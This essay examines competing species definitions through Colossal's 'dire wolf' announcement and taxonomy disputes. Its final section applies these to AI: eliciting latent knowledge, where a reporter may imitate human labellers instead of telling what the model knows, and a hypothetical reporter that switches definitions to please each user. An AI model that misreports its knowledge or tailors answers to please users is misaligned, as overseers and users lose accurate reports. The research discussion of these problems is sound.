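Colossal's researchers read DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone and compared it with the DNA of living relatives. They took cells from the blood of a grey wolf and edited them at 20 places in 14 genes, chosen for their effects on size, build and coat. They then cloned the edited cells and used domestic dogs to carry the embryos. Fifteen of the edits copied dire wolf DNA, and the other five were changes the researchers knew to be safe in grey wolves. For instance, dire wolves had their own versions of three pigment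 genes, but variation in those genes can make grey wolves deaf or blind. The animals' most striking feature, their pale coat, therefore comes partly from disabling two other genes, which does not copy dire wolf DNA.

The genomes of the two species differ at about 12 million DNA letters, according to Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to 'De-extinct' Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started*, a feature first published by Nature. Colossal copied about 15 of those differences.

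Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief science officer, explained the name in Scientific American's *Did Scientists Actually De-Extinct the Dire Wolf?* by saying that the company was using a morphological species concept, which defines species by their form. She said that making a genetically identical animal was neither possible nor the goal. Before she joined Colossal, she had said in Quanta Magazine's *Why De-Extinction Is Impossible but Could Work Anyway* (2022) that the biggest misconception about de-extinction was "that it's possible". These statements may be consistent if she was talking about exact copies in 2022, but the headline on Colossal's announcement is unlikely to have corrected the misconception.

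Under most other definitions, the pups are not dire wolves. They are clones of a grey wolf, so by ancestry they belong with grey wolves. With only 20 edits, they could presumably breed with grey wolves, if they are fertile. They live in a fenced reserve, so they do not occupy a dire wolf's niche. The pups share DNA variants that no other living wolf has, so a strict user of Cracraft's diagnosability definition might one day count their descendants as a new species, but it would not be the dire wolf.

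The three animals may not be dire wolves under the morphological concept either. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which advises the IUCN on wild dogs and their relatives, stated in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (18 April 2025) that the animals "are not dire wolves" and do not qualify as proxies, or stand-ins, for them under IUCN guidelines. The group saw no evidence that they differed in form from grey wolves or resembled dire wolves. It added that a dire wolf would have no niche today, because prey such as mammoths and giant ground sloths are gone and grey wolves have taken over its role.

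Tom Gilbert, a geneticist who advises Colossal and helped study the dire wolf genomes, also doubts the resemblance. He told Scientific American that a dire wolf would have looked like a slightly larger coyote. Colossal replies that DNA from both fossils indicates light-coloured fur. By late June the two males each weighed about 40 kilograms, roughly 20 per cent more than an ordinary grey wolf of their age. Their size is some evidence that they differ from grey wolves, but it doesn't show that they are dire wolves. Outsiders could not easily check the rest because Colossal had released a study of the fossil DNA but none of how it made the animals, as The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean* pointed out.

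In May, Shapiro told New Scientist that "our animals are grey wolves with 20 edits that are cloned", and that people called them dire wolves only colloquially. The headline of Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* presented this as a clarification that Colossal had not brought the species back, though the article judged that she had said little new. When Live Science asked for comment, a Colossal spokesperson repeated that the company had "brought back the dire wolf".

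The pups may be dire wolves on one definition of species and grey wolves on another, but probably no single definition makes them both. If form defines a species, and the pups have the right form, they are dire wolves and not grey wolves. If ancestry does, they are grey wolves and not dire wolves. Similarly, no single definition of "mass" made both of a Newtonian's beliefs about it true. Colossal could avoid the conflict by saying that "grey wolves with 20 edits" describes only how it made the animals, not what they are now, but few readers would understand the phrase that way.

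On 1 December 2026, Colossal announced two more pups, Baer and Ghost, made from a second grey wolf's DNA, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals About the Future* (2026). That headline puts "dire wolves" in quotation marks, while Kluger's *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest* (2026) uses the name without them. The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026) calls the dire wolf the first species resurrected after extinction.

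### Whether a true answer can mislead

Colossal has a reasonable defence on several points. It disclosed the grey wolf cells and the number of edits in the same press release that announced the "rebirth", so it did not conceal what it had done. The company's *Is Colossal's Dire Wolf Really a Dire Wolf?* correctly argues that biologists have no single accepted definition of species. Colossal calls its aim "functional de-extinction", which means producing an animal that resembles an extinct species and is genetically similar to it. It cites IUCN principles from 2016 that also aim for functional equivalents instead of exact replicas.

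Colossal's chief executive, Ben Lamm, told The Free Press that the company could not explain the science properly because The New Yorker published a day before the agreed date, when its own website and videos were not ready. The New Yorker says it never agreed to that date. Love Dalén, another scientific adviser, considers the dispute a trivial one over a common name.

If Colossal is right that the pups look like dire wolves, "The dire wolf is back" is true under a morphological concept. But most readers would also conclude that animals of the kind that died out are alive again. According to Anglia Ruskin University's *Are we really capable of resurrecting extinct animals?*, the public associates de-extinction with something like *Jurassic Park*, while scientists use the word for a range of techniques, including selective breeding and gene editing. Colossal could have predicted this inference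 and knew it was false, so the headline was misleading in the same way as the remark about the closed garage. Anyone who read on would have found the facts about the edits. That makes the company much less culpable than if it had hidden them, but it doesn't help the many people who see only a headline.

In its press release, Colossal described the edits at length but didn't tell readers which definition of species it was using. This is the policy of silently picking a definition, and Coyne remarks in *Colossal Biosciences responds to criticism of the dire wolf de-extinction* (2025) that adopting a morphological concept was clearly in the company's interest. The evolutionary biologist Vincent Lynch, in *Colossal's de-extinction campaign is built on a semantic house of cards*, goes too far in claiming that no definition of species rests on overall similarity, since the morphological concept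 comes close. But biologists who sort specimens by form mostly treat form as a sign of ancestry or interbreeding, and it stops being a reliable sign once someone has engineered it.

One of Colossal's claims is false on any definition of species. The company says on its question-and-answer page that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5 per cent of their DNA and that it has restored precisely the 0.5 per cent that differs, but it copied only fifteen variants out of some 12 million differences.

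Chalmers's ban shows how much of the dispute is about a word. If nobody could say "dire wolf", Shapiro and her critics would agree that the pups are cloned grey wolves with 20 edits. They would still disagree about whether the pups resemble the extinct animal and whether the work helps conservation. So Dalén is right about part of the quarrel, but the name can still have effects. Lynch reports that Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, welcomed the announcement as a time to "fundamentally change how we think about species conservation" and complained that 97 per cent of species put on the endangered list remain there. People who believe that a company can bring species back have less reason to worry about losing them, and the phrase "grey wolves with 20 edits" would have encouraged that belief much less.

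Nield (2026), in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*, reports a proposal by the biologist Andrew Davinack and the biochemist Charlotte Daniels to replace the general claim of de-extinction with several narrower ones, including restoring a lineage, recovering genes, reconstructing traits and filling an ecological role. Colossal attempted to reconstruct traits, so a headline such as "Wolves born with dire wolf traits" would have been more accurate than the original without being longer. In 2003, scientists cloned the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, from preserved cells, but the kid died within minutes. Davinack and Daniels see a stronger case for de-extinction in this case because the cells came from the lineage itself.

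Neanderthals are a useful comparison. Jacquelyn Gill, a palaeoecologist at the University of Maine, told Scientific American that she has more than 14 Neanderthal genes and that nobody would call her a Neanderthal. A child who has just learned that our ancestors had children with Neanderthals may well ask "So am I one?", and you can give the same answer.

### Choosing a definition for its consequences

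The best outside defence of Colossal is that its critics also choose definitions to suit their aims. Alex Trembath, writing in the Breakthrough Journal, accuses environmental scientists of lumping grey wolves and dire wolves together to oppose a company. That misdescribes the critics, who think grey wolves and dire wolves are separate species and that the pups are grey wolves.

His better example is the snail darter, a small fish that held up construction of a dam in Tennessee in the 1970s because it was an endangered species. The ichthyologist Thomas Near and his colleagues now argue that it is the same species as the stargazing darter, which is not threatened, and Near suspects that opposition to the dam influenced the original classification. Zygmunt Plater of Boston College responded that lumping is "a great way to cut back on the Endangered Species Act". Plater may be right, but the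 effect on the act is not evidence of whether the two fish are the same species.

Some conservation biologists openly recommend a definition for its consequences. *Implications of different species concepts for conserving biodiversity* (Frankham, Ballou and colleagues, 2012) is concerned with small, isolated populations, which suffer from inbreeding and lose genetic diversity. Managers can usually rescue such a population by bringing in mates from another one. But chance alone can give a small population a fixed difference, and it may then count as a separate species under the diagnosability version of the phylogenetic concept. The rescue would then be a cross between species, which the law might forbid. Frankham and colleagues instead propose a criterion close to what the zoo keeper wants to know: populations that live apart are separate species only if they exchange very few genes and crosses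 between them would reduce fitness.

Zachos and Lovari (2013), in *Taxonomic inflation and the poverty of the Phylogenetic Species Concept*, add that under this definition populations can become new species just by losing variation. If a population of black and white animals is split in two, one half may by chance lose its last white animal and the other its last black one. The two halves become separate species the moment the last of these animals dies. India's tigers now live in small, isolated groups, so by this logic they might split into many new species on their way to extinction. Groves (2013), in *The nature of species*, defends the phylogenetic concept as the only one that makes claims about species testable. Zachos and Lovari agree that anyone can test whether a group is diagnosable, but they share the older worry that the test gives taxonomists no point at which to stop dividing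 groups into species.

The tiger argument, if sound, is a reason to think the definition is a bad account of species, while the argument from genetic rescue is only a reason not to write it into certain laws. Which definition has the best consequences also depends on the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Robert Attenborough that the phylogenetic concept is better for fighting malaria because it better separates mosquitoes that look alike but do not all carry the parasite. A health ministry and a zoo could each have good reason to use a different definition without showing that the other's was false.

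Choosing definitions in this way can also damage trust. In *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes*, Garnett and Christidis argued in 2007 that people pay for conservation on the assumption that biologists define species objectively. If taxonomists create species to get them protected, the public may see this as dishonest, and if the decision is political, elected politicians have a right to take part in it. Taxonomists may do this less often than feared, since the invented plant's threatened status made no difference in the planned test by Conix and his co-authors.

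Taxonomists would seldom need to do it anyway. Garnett and Christidis reviewed a selection of conservation laws and treaties and found that none clearly excluded groups below the rank of species. The US Endangered Species Act counts subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates as "species", so a population of darters might qualify for protection even if Near is right. CITES covers any "geographically separate population". Between 1992 and 1999, a third of Australia's spending on threatened birds went to subspecies whose species as a whole were not in danger. Coyne and Mayer (2024), in *Carl Zimmer on species and conservation*, argue that people can conserve biological diversity whichever species concept they use.

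The rank still matters in some places. Garnett and Christidis note that many wealthy countries have assessed all their bird subspecies while poorer countries often have not, and that BirdLife International lacked the money to do so worldwide. A threatened bird in a poor country may therefore get attention only if taxonomists call it a species.

Australia's 1999 law allows a minister to declare that a distinct population is a species "for the purposes of this Act". That phrase makes clear that "species" has a special meaning that applies only within that law. A biologist can similarly tell the zoo keeper that two animals are one species for the purposes of breeding.

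### Labelling a name with its source

When a biologist tells the customs officer that two giraffes are the same species "on your list", the last three words specify which classification the biologist is using, because a Latin name alone may not make that clear. For example, Zachos and Lovari use *Cervus elaphus* for the red deer of Europe generally, but in 2011 Colin Groves and Peter Grubb divided those deer into three species and kept that name for the western one. Whether a permit for "*Cervus elaphus*" covers a deer from eastern Europe therefore depends on which classification the permit's writer followed.

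Some biologists specify which group they mean by adding the source to the name after "sec.", short for the Latin *secundum* ("according to"). "*Cervus elaphus* sec. Groves and Grubb 2011" means the group that Groves and Grubb called *Cervus elaphus*. In 2009 Nico Franz and Robert Peet set out a language for comparing such groups. Any two groups are related in one of five ways: they are the same, the first includes the second, the second includes the first, they overlap but each has members the other lacks, or they share no members. For example, Zachos and Lovari's *Cervus elaphus* includes Groves and Grubb's.

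The four valleys with populations A, B, C and D can illustrate all five relations. Suppose two taxonomists, Smith and Jones, each divide the animals into a northern, a middle and a southern species but draw one boundary in different places.

| | Jones's northern (A and B) | Jones's middle (C) | Jones's southern (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's northern (A) | Included in | Separate | Separate |
| Smith's middle (B and C) | Overlaps | Includes | Separate |
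| Smith's southern (D) | Separate | Separate | Same |

If someone asks whether an animal from B and one from C are the same species, a biologist can use the table to answer "yes, according to Smith, and no, according to Jones". Smith and Jones can both accept that answer while still arguing about where the boundary should be.

The table is also useful to a customs officer who has Jones's list and a crate that Smith labelled. If the label reads "southern" or "northern", she can look the animal up under the same name, though Jones's northern species includes more animals than Smith's. But an animal that Smith labelled "middle" could be middle or northern on Jones's list. If she matched the names, she would put every animal from B in the wrong species. She has to find out which valley the animal came from, and if nobody recorded that, she cannot use the table to determine its species on Jones's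 list.

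## Machine translators and questions with several correct answers

The customs officer can find out what "middle" covers because Smith and Jones both published their lists. A machine-learning system's categories form during training, and nobody publishes a list of them. A system that predicts well which animals will breed, spread or die out must keep track of many facts about them, but perhaps not in terms of species. If someone asks it whether two animals are the same species, it has to act as a translator, turning facts it holds in another form into an answer in human words. AI researchers use "ontology" for the things and categories that a person or machine uses to describe the world, and "ontology mismatch" for a difference between two ontologies.

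### Getting a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. If a plan would lead to the diamond being swapped for a convincing fake, the predictor would correctly predict a picture of a diamond, but its calculations would have to take the swap into account. In that loose sense the model knows that the diamond has gone, while a person looking at the picture does not. The knowledge is latent, or hidden, and eliciting it means getting the model to report it.

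The obvious method is to add a second part, the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence, such as whether the diamond is still there after a theft in full view. Two different reporters would score perfectly: the direct translator, which gives the answer that the predictor's calculations support, and the human simulator, which gives the answer that a person would believe after watching the footage. They differ only when the footage would fool the person, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If people label some training cases wrongly, the simulator scores better than the translator because it copies their mistakes.

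Christiano had put the problem into symbols earlier that year:

- S is the set of possible states of the world as a person describes them, for instance as solid objects that move around.
- S′ is the set of possible states as the machine describes them, for instance as small parts that join and separate.
- c is the intended map from S′ to S, which takes each machine description to the human description of the same situation. Here it would group the small parts into objects.

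The machine can then reach an answer by two routes:

Intended answer: footage → the machine's inference in S′ → c → answer

Simulated answer: footage → a person's inference in S → answer

The second route never uses c. Christiano worried that c might be so complicated that a training process that favours simple solutions would produce the simulated answer. In one of his examples, a machine classifies plants and animals differently from us and has no basic category of trees. To say how many trees are in a garden, c first has to sort the garden's plants into human categories. Christiano assumed there is one intended map to find.

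Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a version of this worry is justified. They draw the training environment as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns from the labels. Suppose every training label is right, but some subtly flawed code would fool the engineer later. During training, a model that predicts whether code is correct earns the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer will say. A training method with no preference between equally capable models may therefore produce the second. If the engineer makes mistakes during training in a pattern the model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward will imitate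 the engineer.

The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It covers methods that judge a model only by its answers, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the model. Christiano and colleagues had already reached much the same conclusion informally. They looked for ways to penalise a simulator for being complicated, slow or inconsistent. For each penalty they could describe a case in which it might fail, but they did not conclude that the problem was insoluble.

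Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model have the same variables, and that every question refers to exactly one variable. For questions about species, the second assumption fails even when the first holds.

### Unclear cases

Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside. They count a method as a failure only if the model gives an unambiguously wrong answer about a central case. Swapping the diamond for a fake is a central case of theft, but replacing its atoms one by one over many years is not. They think clear cases may be enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people safe, the harder questions can be worked out later. And if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

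That argument is reasonable for catastrophes, but it doesn't apply to a customs office, where an unclear case isn't a sign that anything has gone wrong. Some giraffe populations are hard to classify, and a machine that checked permits would routinely have to process them. This is not an objection to the argument about safety, because the stakes at customs are much lower.

They discuss a few unclear cases to explain what they want. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute. It may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but they would count the answer "nothing has happened to it" as a failure because it is plainly false. If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, people may disagree about whether the result is a strawberry, but it certainly didn't grow on a plant. In both cases they care little about the label as long as the machine gets the history right. By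 this standard, "one species" and "two species" would both be acceptable answers about the grey lizard and the brown lizard, but "they never breed together" would not.

In another of their examples, which is closer to the species case, a person believes that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the machine's model of the world contains viruses. They want the machine to answer that miasma was present if ten guests catch flu at a party, because the virus is the real cause of the pattern that the person calls miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the machine should answer that there was no miasma. The machine is to find whatever causes the familiar pattern and give it the old name, which works for flu because the pattern has one main cause. A machine that looked for the cause of the clumps people call species would find both gene exchange and selection, and these sometimes pick out different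 groups. Unless something like Barker's feedback theory is right, the machine would have several candidates for the name "species".

### Three maps for one question

Christiano and colleagues do not discuss species, so the next argument is an inference from their set-up and not one of their results.

Suppose a machine has a complete and accurate record of many populations, including the genes that pass between them, their fixed differences and their ways of life. These records make up S′. An ordinary person's picture, S, has only one entry for each pair of animals: "same species", yes or no. At least three maps lead from the records to that entry:

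- c₁ enters "yes" if the two populations exchange genes freely.
- c₂ enters "yes" if no fixed, inherited difference separates them.
- c₃ enters "yes" if they share a niche.

For two robins, all three maps give "yes", and for a robin and a crow they all give "no". The trainers use pairs like these because people are sure of the answers, and people are sure largely because every definition gives the same one. Any score that depends only on these labels will therefore be equal for all three maps, and adding more pairs of robins and crows would not help distinguish them. The maps disagree on the lizards, where c₁ gives "yes" and c₂ gives "no", but the training data contain no lizards.

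Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a similar gap in what people's feedback reveals about their values. In their model, a person judges an AI's behaviour by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person likes that feature. Lang and Forré prove that a researcher who knows which features the person believes are present can recover the weights if the examples cover enough different combinations of features.

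The same algebra works for the meaning of a word. Score each pair of animals 1 or 0 for free gene exchange (g), for having no fixed difference (d) and for a shared niche (n), and suppose that the verdict "same species" is

w₁g + w₂d + w₃n

with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two robins score 1 on every feature and the label is "yes", so the weights must add up to 1. A robin and a crow score 0 on every feature, so the sum is 0 whatever the weights are. That leaves one equation for three unknowns. All the weight could be on gene exchange, all on fixed differences, all on niche, or spread among them. To fix the weights, the trainers would need labels for at least two more pairs with different combinations of features, and those are the pairs that people are unsure about.

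The trainers could ask taxonomists, but taxonomists disagree about such cases too, as they did about the invented frog. Training on majority verdicts would produce a definite answer, but it would teach the machine to predict how a panel votes. The trainers want to avoid predicting the labeller in the vault case, but in the lizard case it is hard to say what else the machine should predict.

The trainers might instead match the two ontologies by their structure. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed something like this for an agent whose goals refer to an outdated model of the world. The agent looks for a function from the new model to the old one and applies its old goals to the result. The function should depend on how the parts of each model behave, not on their labels. This would help with a breeder who connects "same species" mainly with fertile young,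 because c₁ preserves that connection best. It would help much less with someone who expects members of a species to breed together, look alike and live alike, because each map breaks one of those connections for some pair.

If neither labels nor structure settles the matter, training may still settle it by accident. A machine that stores its records as DNA sequences might need less calculation to check for a fixed difference than to estimate gene exchange, and training that favours simple solutions would then produce c₂. The recount of the world's birds showed that this could double the number of species the machine reports, and the only reason for the increase would be that c₂ takes less calculation.

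### Choosing the convenient answer

The labels don't require the reporter to use the same map every time. Suppose there are ten grey-area pairs, and for each pair at least one map gives "yes" and another gives "no". A reporter that keeps to one map can produce at most three patterns of answers, while one that switches between maps can produce any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and every answer will still be true on some definition.

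Such a reporter could tell a dam builder that a rare fish is the same species as a common one, and tell a campaigner against the dam that it is not. If training rewards both correct answers about easy pairs and pleasing the user, this behaviour would get the highest score. The machine would not need to plan to deceive anyone. Friedl and colleagues' definition of a model that learns the wrong goal would not cover this case. It requires the model to do very badly by the original goal in new situations, and here the original goal does not determine which answer is better.

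Consistency checks would catch some switching. Suppose the reporter says population A is the same species as B, and B the same as C, but A and C are different species. This inconsistency would not prove that the reporter switched maps, because c₁ alone could give the same answers if A and C each exchange genes freely with B but not with each other. The trainers would first have to make each map transitive, for instance by having c₁ give "yes" whenever a chain of interbreeding connects two populations. Then no single map could produce all three answers. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters for more general kinds of inconsistency, though they suspect that a sufficiently capable reporter could learn to look consistent.

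A reporter that picked one convenient definition and kept to it would pass every such check. Critics accuse Colossal of doing this with the dire wolf. A reporter could also use one definition for fish and another for wolves, as biologists often do for good reasons. The checks therefore cannot show whether a definition suits the organisms or just the machine's owner.

### Flagging the disagreement and describing consequences

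Grey-area pairs are easier to train on if the reporter may answer "it depends on the definition". People who are unsure whether the lizards are one species can still be sure that the definitions disagree about them. The trainers can then label the lizards "it depends on the definition" and penalise a reporter that answers "yes". They can also penalise it for answering "it depends" about two robins, where that answer would be evasive.

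They still have to decide which definitions count. If they include one that treats two populations as the same species whenever there is any gene flow between them, the reporter will have to flag horses and donkeys. They also have to decide which pairs are easy and which, like wolves and coyotes, fall in the grey area. But they can make these decisions in public, before anyone knows whose dam or permit will depend on them. That seems better than letting the machine decide one question at a time.

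Christiano considered a similar case, in which a woman has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will not make her ill. If the human picture has only "sick" and "not sick", c has to return one of them. He thought it would be better for the AI to explain the complication. He did not think an explanation was necessary for safety, but the case made him less sure that researchers should aim for a machine that simply applies c.

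A zoo keeper can't decide what to do from a flag, so the machine could instead answer in terms of consequences the keeper understands, such as whether two giraffes would have fertile calves. Christiano has argued that events beyond human understanding matter only if they have consequences people do understand, and the same seems largely true of species. Hardly anyone needs to know whether two animals are the same species except to work out the consequences for breeding, permits or conservation.

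The original difficulty then returns. If nobody has crossed these two giraffes, the trainers cannot label the question, and the reporter may have learned to give a typical biologist's guess even when its own calculations support a different answer. The impossibility theorem does apply here, because the question refers to one variable that both sides share. The advantage is that the answer is either right or wrong, and the keeper may eventually find out which. The machine could still mislead by choosing which consequences to mention, so it would have to know the asker's purpose or ask about it, just as a biologist would.

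### Concepts that carry over and concepts that need teaching

Some concepts should translate correctly without special care. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain it with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable must be something you can work out from either of two separate parts of the evidence, and once you know it, learning one part must not help you predict the other. Their proof still works if a variable meets these conditions only approximately, and no weaker conditions would give the guarantee without further assumptions.

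A familiar species nearly meets both conditions. You can recognise a dog from its skull or from its bark, and once you know it is a dog, you can learn only a little more about its bark from its skull. That may be why nearly any translator would get dogs and cats right. The lizards fail the first condition because you can tell which hill they come from by their colour but not by most of their genes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a division of the lizards by hill, though a biologist who has both kinds of evidence can still explain the division to anyone.

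A machine may also use a concept that people lack. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. Its example is someone who thinks the earth is flat and expects that moving closer to one pole always means moving away from the other. A traveller who goes straight down gets closer to both. The two familiar concepts, closeness to one pole and closeness to the other, seem to contradict each other until the person learns about depth. The paper calls a missing concept "frustrating" if its relations to two known concepts imply the opposite of the relation that people expect between those two.

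To look for frustration, they train one model to predict using only concepts that people have named, and compare those concepts with unnamed features that a second program finds in a larger model. Their measure gives most weight to differences that affect the prediction. One test was to tell gulls from terns in photographs. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tended to occur together, but a solid wing pattern tended to occur with white upperparts and without a gull-like shape. When they added the wing pattern to the named concepts, the conflict between the other two decreased. The same happened in a test of sarcasm in 28,000 headlines when they added emotional intensity to positive and negative sentiment.

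This is weak evidence that the measure can detect unknown concepts. Parisini and colleagues chose sets of three concepts whose correlations they already knew to conflict, and both results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.0488). The measure might eventually show biologists that a machine tracks a concept they have no name for. It would not help with the lizards, because biologists already have names for all the relevant concepts and disagree about which one "species" should stand for.

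Once people know that a concept is missing, they need a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines should develop new words for each other's concepts, much as Ereshefsky proposed "biospecies" and "ecospecies". Their best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts is a 2023 study in which researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters. All four had won world titles, so the study is weak evidence about what a zoo keeper could learn.

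Hewitt and his co-authors also taught new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. They adjusted only the numbers that represent each new word, until prompts containing it produced the kind of response they wanted. In one experiment the word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right one. With the word in the prompt, the guesses varied much more and the chance rose sharply.

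They also tried the reverse direction, training a word for Gemma's own idea of a good response on pairs of answers that Gemma had scored high and low. Responses to requests for something extremely good in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale, compared with 3.2 for extremely not good. The gap is small, but the word did help reveal that refusals were often the answers Gemma scored lowest. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused to give one.

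In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked a newer version of Gemma to describe such words, after it had seen only examples of their use and no definitions. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the responses changed in the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples, and the longer descriptions closed 83 per cent. For a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, however, the description closed only 32 per cent of the gap.

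One result shows why relying on this test is risky. Researchers had trained a word to mean a single-sentence answer, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, its list included "lack". No English speaker would guess the connection. Yet adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and another Google model's median response from 37 sentences to 4. A description can therefore work on machines even when people can't understand it. If a machine explained its own category of finches to a zoologist, a better test would be whether the zoologist could then sort new finches as the machine does.

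### Where the comparison with biologists fails

A zoologist could expect a colleague to pass that test. Biologists who disagree about species still share most of their ontology, including populations, genes and museum specimens. A biologist can translate their view for a zoo keeper in one sentence, such as "I count them as one species if they exchange genes." The keeper can ask what that means, and a rival can apply the same rule to the same animals and check whether the answers match. A patient historian could learn even the incommensurable vocabularies that Kuhn described.

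Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where a machine's picture of the world differs from the human one too messily to be described as a more detailed or more general version of it. A system might predict very accurately which crosses will succeed without any part of it corresponding to gene exchange. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean for a model to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its picture of the world. Such a machine might have no good answer about the lizards, although a biologist has several.

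Language models are a less extreme case because they learn from what biologists have written. A model can define the biological, phylogenetic and ecological concepts and explain how they differ. But Christiano and colleagues warn that as models improve, it may become less clear whether they are explaining their own beliefs or only predicting what a person would say. A fluent definition of "biospecies" shows that a model can produce the definition, but it is much weaker evidence that the model's verdicts depend on it. Zoologists can check by comparing its verdicts on unfamiliar animals with DNA samples and breeding records. They have no such check for a category that only the machine uses, unless they can first learn from it what to look for.
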